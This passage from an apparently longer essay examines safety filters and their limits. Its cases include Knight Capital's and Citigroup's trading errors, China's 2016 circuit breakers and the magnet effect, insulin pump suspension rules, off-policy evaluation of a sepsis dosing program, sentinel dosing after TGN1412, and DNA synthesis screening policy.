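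Staff had several chances to intervene. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then ran the old function too. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders, but Knight had no clear guidance on when to do that.

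### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup had more controls, and they stopped most of a much larger error. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a London trader who meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the one for dollars, which created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
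|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | – | – | $444bn |
| Hard limits on individual orders | 58 | $248bn | $196bn |
| Missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7bn | $189bn |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | 242 | $163bn | $24.6bn |

An algorithm was spreading the orders over the day, so only $1.4 billion of shares had sold when the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, 14 minutes after placing them. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

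The trader had seen a window with 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which nobody on the trading desk could override. The trader dismissed all the others with one click. A second window then showed the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader could see the size of the error on the screen, whereas the people who approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment had to work out what the commands did.

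Missing data made the error harder to spot. The price of the index was unavailable, so the software used −1 and displayed a value of −58 million, which looked like the number the trader expected. The missing price also affected a dismissible warning for baskets above $100 million, which stated only that the total could not be found. A gate that blocks actions when data is missing, like the one by Sankar and colleagues, would have stopped the order at this point.

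The hard limits applied to each order separately. At $2 billion per order, 349 orders could have added up to almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, and it was set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concludes that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket. Calculating a basket's total value requires current prices but no forecast.

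One of the controls that did depend on a forecast worked badly. It suspended an order once the share's price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The control suspended only eight orders, while limits on message rates, which don't depend on market volatility, caused at least 226 suspensions.

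### China's four days of trading halts

Unlike the controls at Knight and Citigroup, which dealt with mistakes inside a single firm, a market-wide halt deals with the combined decisions of millions of people, who know a halt is possible and can trade before it starts.

China introduced market-wide halts at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both thresholds, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January. Tang (2016), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*, writes that the index reached the first threshold that day at about 9:42 and the second two minutes after the pause, so the market was open for about 15 minutes in total.

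The halts also came slightly late. Calculating the index and stopping trades took time, so the actual falls were 5.38% and 7.21%.

On 5 January the regulator still defended the halts. Its statement, printed in Science and Technology Daily's *Securities Regulator Responds on Share Sales and Circuit Breakers* (2016), argued that they had given investors some time to cool off and that the market would need to adjust to a new rule. Two days later it suspended them. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) quotes the regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, who denied that the halts were the main cause of the slump but conceded that they had done more harm than good. The regulator's explanation, which the Danish weekly Økonomisk Ugebrev published in translation, describes a "magnet effect" in which some investors sold early as the index neared a threshold, to avoid being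 locked in, and their sales pushed the index past it.

Four days of trading are too few to show how much of the fall this effect caused. Investors also feared a wave of sales by major shareholders, because a restriction on such sales was due to expire on 8 January. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to news and increased volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that hit their individual daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the pull toward the ceiling was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. This suggests one filter can strengthen the side effects of another, but the sample was small, and researchers disagree about whether the index itself was pulled from the first threshold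 to the second.

### How an expected halt can speed up a fall

A magnet effect can arise without panic. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) derives one from a model in which all investors plan ahead and the market has no other flaws. In the model, optimists and pessimists disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares.

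Without halts, the share price is the harmonic average of what the two groups think the share is worth, weighted by their wealth. For similar values, this is close to the ordinary average. If the optimists value a share at $100 and own 90% of the wealth, and the pessimists value it at $98, the price is about $99.80.

Now suppose the market is about to close early. If bad news came during the closure, investors who hold shares with borrowed money could not sell and might be unable to repay their loans. The optimists therefore sell shares until they have no debt. The price must then be low enough for the pessimists to hold shares too, so it falls by $1.80 to $98 without any news about the company. This happens however little of the wealth the pessimists own.

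Investors expect this drop, so the price starts to fall faster before it reaches the threshold. With a halt at a 5% fall, daily volatility in the model reached 6% near the threshold early in the day, compared with a peak of about 3.2% without halts. The effect was strongest when pessimists owned little of the wealth. In the example, if they owned half of it, the price would start at about $99 and have only $1 to fall.

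Higher volatility makes a halt more likely. If a randomly moving price is 1% above the threshold with half an hour left in a 6.5-hour trading day, its chance of touching the threshold is 26% at a volatility of 3.2% and 55% at 6%. This comparison overstates the effect because volatility in the model reaches 6% only at the threshold.

In the model, the halt still made daily price swings above 6.5% rarer, but it made swings between 4.5% and 6.5% more common. Chen and colleagues warn that regulators who choose a threshold using records from before the halts existed will underestimate how often the market reaches it. Adding the filter changes how the market behaves, and those records don't reflect that change.

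In the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) test these predictions on real trades. Vereckey reports that they used data from 2013 to 2020 on S&P 500 futures, which are contracts that track the index. As the market came closer to a halt, trading increased, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, and further sharp falls became more likely. This fits the theory, but the pattern alone cannot show how much the halts contributed, because a market close to a halt has by definition just fallen a long way, and large falls tend to be volatile anyway.

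Hui Chen, the lead author, recommends changing halts rather than abolishing them. He favors wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, such as China's, and triggers based on direct signs that trading has broken down. He saw no obvious signs of such a breakdown as the American market approached its halts in March 2020. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in the paper's model, but traders could learn to anticipate that trigger as well.

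### Evidence that halts help

Halts are easiest to justify when prices move because of a mistake or a temporary shortage of buyers. A pause gives people time to find the error or buyers time to arrive. When prices fall because of real news, a halt only postpones the fall. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) tested halts and price limits in a simulated market that received a stream of erroneous orders. With either one, the price did not fall significantly, and it began to rise once the errors stopped. The filter had little chance of going wrong in this test because the orders it held back were known to be mistakes.

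Guillaumie and colleagues, who worked at or with the EU's markets regulator, examined 4,250 halts in individual shares and funds on European exchanges in 2016. Volatility was lower in the ten minutes after a halt than in the ten minutes before it, but it had not fallen significantly in the first two minutes. The gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive.

The researchers acknowledge that they had no control group. Halts follow unusually sharp price moves, and volatility might have fallen afterwards even without a halt. The main analysis also left out halts that followed each other within ten minutes, which are probably the cases where a filter matters most. But the day after Britain's referendum on EU membership provides some evidence about halts in a crisis. European exchanges halted individual shares 1,250 times that day, and the researchers report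 no market-wide failure.

Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that a halt may not improve trading in the halted share but helps to stop trouble from spreading to other shares when the market is falling. A later version of their work deals with the lack of a control group by comparing halts with near misses, in which a price came within one percentage point of the threshold.

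These results are compatible with the magnet effect. The European and London studies examine what follows halts in single shares, while Chen and colleagues study what happens before the whole market stops. An investor who cannot sell one share can still reduce risk by selling others, but a market-wide halt removes that option. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, add that simple, public rules have a drawback. They found that prices of S&P 500 futures mostly overshot their fundamental values around breaking news, and they argue that halts keep prices from absorbing such news when it arrives.

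### A limit for each firm and a limit for the market

The two kinds of filter can also work against each other. Suppose an investor's wealth W must never fall below a floor F. The natural barrier function is h = W − F. If the investor holds shares worth e, and their price can fall by at most a fraction g before the next chance to trade, the portfolio stays above the floor as long as

e·g ≤ W − F.

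If an investor has wealth W = $100 million, wants to keep at least F = $80 million, and assumes prices can fall by at most g = 25% between trades, the investor may hold $80 million in shares. Investors have used this rule, called "constant proportion portfolio insurance", since the 1980s. Its only assumptions about prices are g and that someone will always buy. A shield for a portfolio needs an equivalent assumption, because its abstraction must list the possible price moves between two trades.

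If share prices fall by 10%, the investor's shares are worth $72 million and total wealth is $92 million. The rule now permits only $48 million in shares, so the investor has to sell $24 million. Each investor who follows the rule is safer after selling, but if many of them sell at once, prices fall further and they have to sell again. The presidential commission that investigated the October 1987 crash found that selling by portfolio insurers, who followed rules of this kind, had contributed to it. It also recommended market-wide halts.

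A halt makes g larger because investors must wait longer to trade. If an investor expects the market to close and raises g from 25% to 40%, the permitted holding drops from $80 million to $50 million before any loss has occurred. An investor who holds more than $50 million must then sell to comply with their own filter, so the market's filter has caused the sale.

Limits on the size of orders avoid this feedback, since a falling price doesn't tighten them. But they protect the market only if they are small compared with what it can absorb. After the incident, in which mistaken sales of $1.4 billion accompanied a 4% fall in European shares, Citigroup gave its London desk a $4 billion limit on baskets. The fall came on a quiet holiday morning, and other traders may have added to it, but a mistake well within the new limit could still disturb the market. Also, 50 firms could each sell $1 billion,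 by mistake or for the same reason, without exceeding their own limits, and the market would receive $50 billion of orders.

Rule 15c3-5 applies to an order whether a person, a conventional algorithm or a language model decided on it, so brokers can put an AI trading agent behind the checks they already have. Those checks may be inadequate. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, still reported in its 2026 *Market Access Rule* that its inspections had found firms without reasonable order limits or capital thresholds. Agents built on the same few language models may also react similarly to the same news. No broker's filter can detect that, because each filter checks only the orders of that broker's own customers.

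## Filters in medicine and biology

For a few medical decisions, a filter can rely on a forecast. Unlike traders who sell early when they expect a trading halt, cells do not react to a filter in advance, and doctors can measure some things about a patient every few minutes. For other decisions, no good forecast exists, or people have trusted a bad one. The four cases here are ordered from the best available model to the worst: insulin pumps, drug doses in intensive care, the first human doses of a new drug, and orders for synthetic DNA.

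### Insulin pumps that act on a forecast

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Many wear a glucose sensor and a pump that delivers insulin under the skin day and night. Too much insulin can push blood sugar dangerously low. According to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2011), low blood sugar that lasts two to four hours may lead to seizures, and the patient may be unconscious and unable to respond to an alarm.

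The first pumps with a filter stopped delivering insulin when the sensor reading reached a preset limit and the wearer ignored the alarm. This shortens a low but cannot prevent it, because the pump waits until glucose has already reached the failure set. Later pumps act on a forecast. *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes the rule in one of them, the MiniMed 640G. Let G be the current reading, L the patient's low limit and G₃₀ the predicted reading in 30 minutes, all in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The pump suspends insulin when

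G ≤ L + 70 and G₃₀ ≤ L + 20.

Suppose the limit is 60, the glucose reading is 110 and the forecast extends the current trend. If glucose is falling by 0.5 mg/dL per minute, the forecast is 95 and the pump keeps running. If it is falling by 1.5 per minute, the forecast is 65 and the pump stops. Insulin delivery resumes after two hours at most, unless the wearer intervenes. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* describes another pump, the Basal-IQ, which can resume delivery as soon as glucose starts to rise.

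This filter has to predict only one measured quantity over half an hour. It supports the claim by defenders of guaranteed safe AI that a filter can be useful without simulating the whole body. Its fallback, stopping insulin, is also safe for a while. Doctors worried that this would send blood sugar too high, especially after a false alarm. By 2011 they had reported only mild rises and minimal levels of ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. A much longer stop can be fatal, so the pump has to resume insulin delivery.

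In trials on people, these filters have reduced lows but not prevented most of them. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* reviews 11 studies with 1,130 participants, ten of them randomised trials. Manufacturers paid for five of the trials and gave other support to three more. In ASPIRE In-Home, a three-month trial with 247 participants published in 2013, people whose pumps stopped at the limit had 1.5 night-time lows a week, compared with 2.2 for those whose pumps did not. Four people in the second group had a severe low, and nobody in the first group did. PROLOG, a 2018 trial of the Basal-IQ's predictive filter, had 103 participants, who each spent three weeks with the filter and three without. The filter cut the time below 70 mg/dL from 3.2% to 2.6%, or from about 46 minutes a day to 37, without raising average glucose.

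### The simulator, meals and exercise

In 2008 the FDA, the American drug and device regulator, also accepted a much more detailed model, a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua, in place of animal trials. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (2026) describes its 300 virtual patients, a third of them children and a third adolescents. The simulator models the stomach, the gut, glucose and insulin, and errors in the sensor and pump. It can simulate a day in under two seconds. *Diabetes Technology* (2012) warns that good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in patients. Its value is in weeding out bad controllers before anyone wears them. Researchers now also use it to test filters on learned controllers. For example, *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) tests one on ten virtual adults and ten virtual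 children.

Even this simulator had a large gap. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, the same meal had the same effect at breakfast, lunch and dinner, according to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* (2026). Real patients' response to insulin varies over the day, and the developers added this variation in the 2017 version.

Meals and exercise cause more trouble for a pump than for a simulator, because the pump may have no data on them. If someone has just eaten, the readings may still be falling while sugar is on its way from the gut, so the pump stops insulin shortly before the body needs more of it. Exercise causes the more dangerous error. Suppose the wearer's glucose is steady at 110 mg/dL when they start to run, then falls by 2 mg/dL per minute. If the pump detects the trend after five minutes, the reading is 100 and the forecast is 40, so the pump stops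 insulin. At that rate, glucose will cross the limit of 60 in another 20 minutes. Insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours, and the pump can neither remove it nor supply sugar, so the wearer has to eat something.

The filter is best at preventing slow falls in blood glucose, such as those during sleep. In *Performance of a predictive algorithm in sensor-augmented pump therapy*, Abraham, de Bock and colleagues (2015) describe a harder test, in which they deliberately caused low blood glucose with exercise, an extra dose of insulin or a higher overnight insulin rate. The sensor also adds error because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2024) calls a noisy stand-in for blood glucose.

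### Drug doses learned from hospital records

For many treatments, nobody has equations as good as those for glucose, but hospitals have records of what doctors did. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a program that learned from such records how to treat sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with fluids and, if blood pressure stays low, with vasopressors, drugs that raise it. More than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020).

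The program learned from 17,083 intensive-care patients. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it divides each stay into four-hour blocks, assigns the patient to one of 750 states in each block, and suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor. This is a Markov decision process that uses the 750 states as an abstraction of the patient's condition.

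In records that the researchers had set aside for testing, fewer patients died when the doctors' doses had matched the program's suggestions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* (2020) presents this as a sign that such programs could far surpass a doctor's lifetime of experience. Another explanation could also be that doctors depart from the usual doses when a patient looks especially ill, and those patients die more often whatever the dose. If the doctor's impression is not in the records, no analysis of the records can separate the two explanations. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) notes more generally that records show what doctors chose, not what would have happened under another treatment.

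Statisticians try to fill this gap by giving more weight to patients whose treatment happened to resemble the program's advice. The weight of patient i is

wᵢ = the product, over all decisions, of π(a | s)/μ(a | s),

where π is the probability that the program would choose the dose a in state s, and μ is the probability that the doctors would. The program's estimated result is then the weighted average of the patients' results. Since nobody knows μ for human doctors, it has to be another estimate.

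*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* explains how this method can give a terrible policy a high score. Suppose 80 of 100 patients are moderately ill and 76 of them survive, while 20 are critically ill and ten survive. The doctors treated all the critical patients. A program copies the doctors for the moderately ill patients but never treats the critical ones. The method gives every critical patient a weight of zero because no record matches the program's advice, so the ten deaths in that group are not counted. The program's estimated survival rate is therefore 76 out of 80, or 95%, compared with 86% for the doctors.

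A program that differs a lot from doctors also leaves few records to judge it by. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²,

which shows how many equally weighted patients would be as informative. In *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (2024), which presents a program for dosing a sedative, the effective sample was three out of 2,531 patients. In a second hospital dataset it was eight out of 274. It is easy to see how this happens. If a program agrees with the doctors on half of all decisions, independently each time, it agrees on all 18 four-hour decisions of a three-day stay for about one patient in 260,000.

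The certificate that Baheri and Wei compute from logs could establish little from these records. The AI Clinician has 750 states and 25 combinations of doses, which make 18,750 pairs of state and dose. If three days of records per patient were spread evenly across these pairs, each would have about 16 samples. By Baheri and Wei's formula, the risk of death after each dose would then be uncertain by 65 percentage points in either direction, even if the states captured everything that mattered.

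A hospital can still filter such a program's output. It can set a fixed maximum dose, which, like a broker's limit on order size, requires no forecast for the individual patient. It could also reject doses that doctors have rarely given in similar cases. Only a trial that assigns treatments deliberately could show that the remaining doses are good for the patient. Until such a trial is done, the 2026 sepsis review recommends treating the programs' output as hypotheses and leaving the decision to a clinician.

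### The first human dose of a new drug

Before a drug is first given to a person, there are no patient records, so researchers rely on animals and cell cultures. On 13 March 2006, six healthy men in London received TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases by acting on T cells, a type of immune cell. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had caused no harm in monkeys, according to *Beyond Body Weight* (2026). All six men developed a life-threatening "cytokine storm", in which immune cells release large amounts of inflammatory signals throughout the body. At least four had failing organs, and some never fully recovered.

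According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, the leading explanation is that one kind of T cell carries the antibody's target in humans but not in those monkeys. *Living in LALA land?* argues that researchers also underestimated the role of another part of the antibody. *TGN1412* points out that the monkeys had released small amounts of the same signals, which should have prompted more caution.

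The factor of 500 was a margin for error, like the margin in a robust barrier function. It would have protected the men if humans had been 100 times as sensitive as monkeys to the same effect, but the harm came from an effect that the monkeys could hardly show.

The staff had also infused the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before anyone could learn from the first man's reaction. An expert group led by Gordon Duff investigated, and its recommendations changed how researchers run first trials in humans. The European Medicines Agency's revised guideline calls for tests on human tissue and a starting dose based on the smallest one expected to have any effect. It also calls for "sentinel" dosing, in which one person goes first. A typical trial now works like this:

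1. One volunteer receives the starting dose.
2. The staff wait for a period fixed in advance and watch for reactions.
3. If there is no serious reaction, the rest of the group receives the same dose.
4. The researchers compare the group's results with stopping rules written before the trial.
5. If no rule applies, a new group starts with a somewhat higher dose.

This is a runtime filter that replaces most of the prediction with observation. It approves each dose based on what happened after a smaller or earlier one. Like SafeOpt, which tunes machines in small steps, it assumes that a slightly higher dose will not have a drastically different effect. It also assumes that the next volunteer will react roughly as the previous ones did, and that any harm will appear before the next dose.

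Sending one person first helps most when the harm is nearly certain. Let p be the chance that a dose seriously harms a volunteer. If six people receive it together, the expected number harmed is 6p. If one goes first and the trial stops after a bad reaction, the number is

p + (1 − p) · 5p.

Dosing one volunteer first, and the other five only if the first has no reaction, reduces the expected number harmed from six to one if the drug harms everyone who takes it, as TGN1412 seems to have done. If each volunteer has a 10% chance of being harmed, the expected number only falls from 0.6 to 0.55, because the first volunteer will probably be fine. Even if none of the six reacts, the true risk could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence, so the trial provides little evidence against rarer harms.

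The filter fails when harm appears after the waiting period ends. In a 1993 clinical trial, the antiviral drug fialuridine caused liver failure, and five patients died and two needed liver transplants. Tests in several animal species had not revealed the problem, because the transporter that carries the drug into mitochondria does so only in humans. The damage became apparent only after about three months of treatment, and some patients kept getting worse after they stopped taking the drug. Researchers who waited a day, or even a month, after the first patient would have approved every dose. If one new patient had started each week, 13 people would have been taking the drug by the time the first fell ill. The researchers could have waited three months between patients, but they would have needed to know that three months was long enough.

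### Orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists order DNA by sending a supplier its sequence as text, so a filter can check an order before the DNA is made. Nobody can reliably predict what an arbitrary sequence could do in a living organism, so screening tools compare the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. A match leads to further checks on the customer and the purpose, since most people who order such material are doing legitimate research. The tools work well on known hazards. In a recent benchmark, six major tools generally detected more than 95% of sequences of concern, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (Cerles, Dingus-Simmons and Casagrande, 2026). But only an estimated 15% of suppliers worldwide screen their orders.

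On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the suppliers.

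The policy also covers benchtop machines that make DNA. They must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Like the gate by Sankar and colleagues, these machines must block when information is missing. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

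The policy does not apply to privately funded buyers. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would provide a basis for this. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening.

Britain has had voluntary screening guidance since October 2024. The European Commission proposed a mandatory system in December 2025, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it in 2027 and report that a similar bill in New Zealand has stalled. An international standard, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) notes that countries do not have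 to adopt it.

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

A related problem gives some indication of how far biology is from a model that predicts function and could eventually replace the list. The problem is to predict how a cell responds when researchers change the activity of its genes. This should be easier in some respects, because the genes and the cells are already familiar.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models, which are trained on data from millions of cells before being adapted to a task. The first test used an experiment in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of human cancer cells. The researchers trained the models on all the single-gene changes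 and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half. They repeated this with five random splits.

For comparison, they used a formula that learns nothing from pairs. If y₀ is the activity of a gene in untreated cells, and y_A and y_B are its activity after each single change, the formula predicts

y_A + y_B − y₀

for the two changes together, measured on a logarithmic scale. If one change adds 2 units and the other adds 1, the formula predicts an increase of 3. All seven models had substantially larger errors than this sum.

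For a safety filter, the most important pairs are those with a surprising combined effect. In the example, an increase of 1.5 would mean that the two changes dampen each other, and an increase of 5 would mean that they amplify each other. The researchers found 5,035 surprises among 124,000 measurements. None of the models detected them better than a baseline that always predicted no change. The models rarely predicted amplification and were usually wrong when they did.

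In a second test, the models had to predict the effects of changing genes when those changes were absent from the training data. None consistently did better than predicting the average response in that data. The best method was a simple linear model first trained on a separate experiment in which biologists changed genes and measured the response. Training on millions of undisturbed cells gave only a small benefit, so observation was a poor substitute for experiment, as it was with the hospital records.

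The study used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, and the researchers asked the models' developers to check their code. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (2025), Wong, Hill and Moccia of the drug company Pfizer also beat the best deep-learning models with a simple baseline. In *Systema* (2025), three well-known models performed about as well as simple averages on ten datasets.

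Newer evidence is more mixed. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) reviews several later benchmarks that use other measures of success. Foundation models do better on some of them, and the review describes the question as open. The right measure depends on the purpose. A drug company looking for promising experiments can accept many wrong predictions if a few are useful, but a filter needs a bound on how often the model misses a harmful effect, which a better average score does not provide.

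### Where a model-based filter is justified

Suspending insulin is the only one of the four decisions where a filter can reasonably rely on a model today. The forecast covers half an hour, the sensor soon shows whether it was right, and an unnecessary suspension rarely does much harm. Most importantly, researchers have tested the whole filter in randomised trials, so the evidence for it does not depend on the simulator being correct. A similar filter for another treatment would need the same kind of evidence.

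In the other cases, a model could still add caution. Tests on human cells can lower a starting dose, and a program that predicts what a DNA sequence does could flag an order that matches nothing on the list. But a reassuring prediction should not cancel the waiting period after the first volunteer is dosed, or clear an order that matches the list. If the model can only add blocks, the hazards it misses leave people no less safe than before, as long as nobody relaxes the other checks. It will also cause more false blocks, which are tolerable when a healthy volunteer goes without an experimental drug or a laboratory waits an extra day for its DNA.

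A filter that only blocks doses is not necessarily safe in sepsis, because withholding a vasopressor can kill the patient, just as giving too much can. The filter must correctly predict what happens without the dose, but hospital records contain few critically ill patients whom doctors left untreated.
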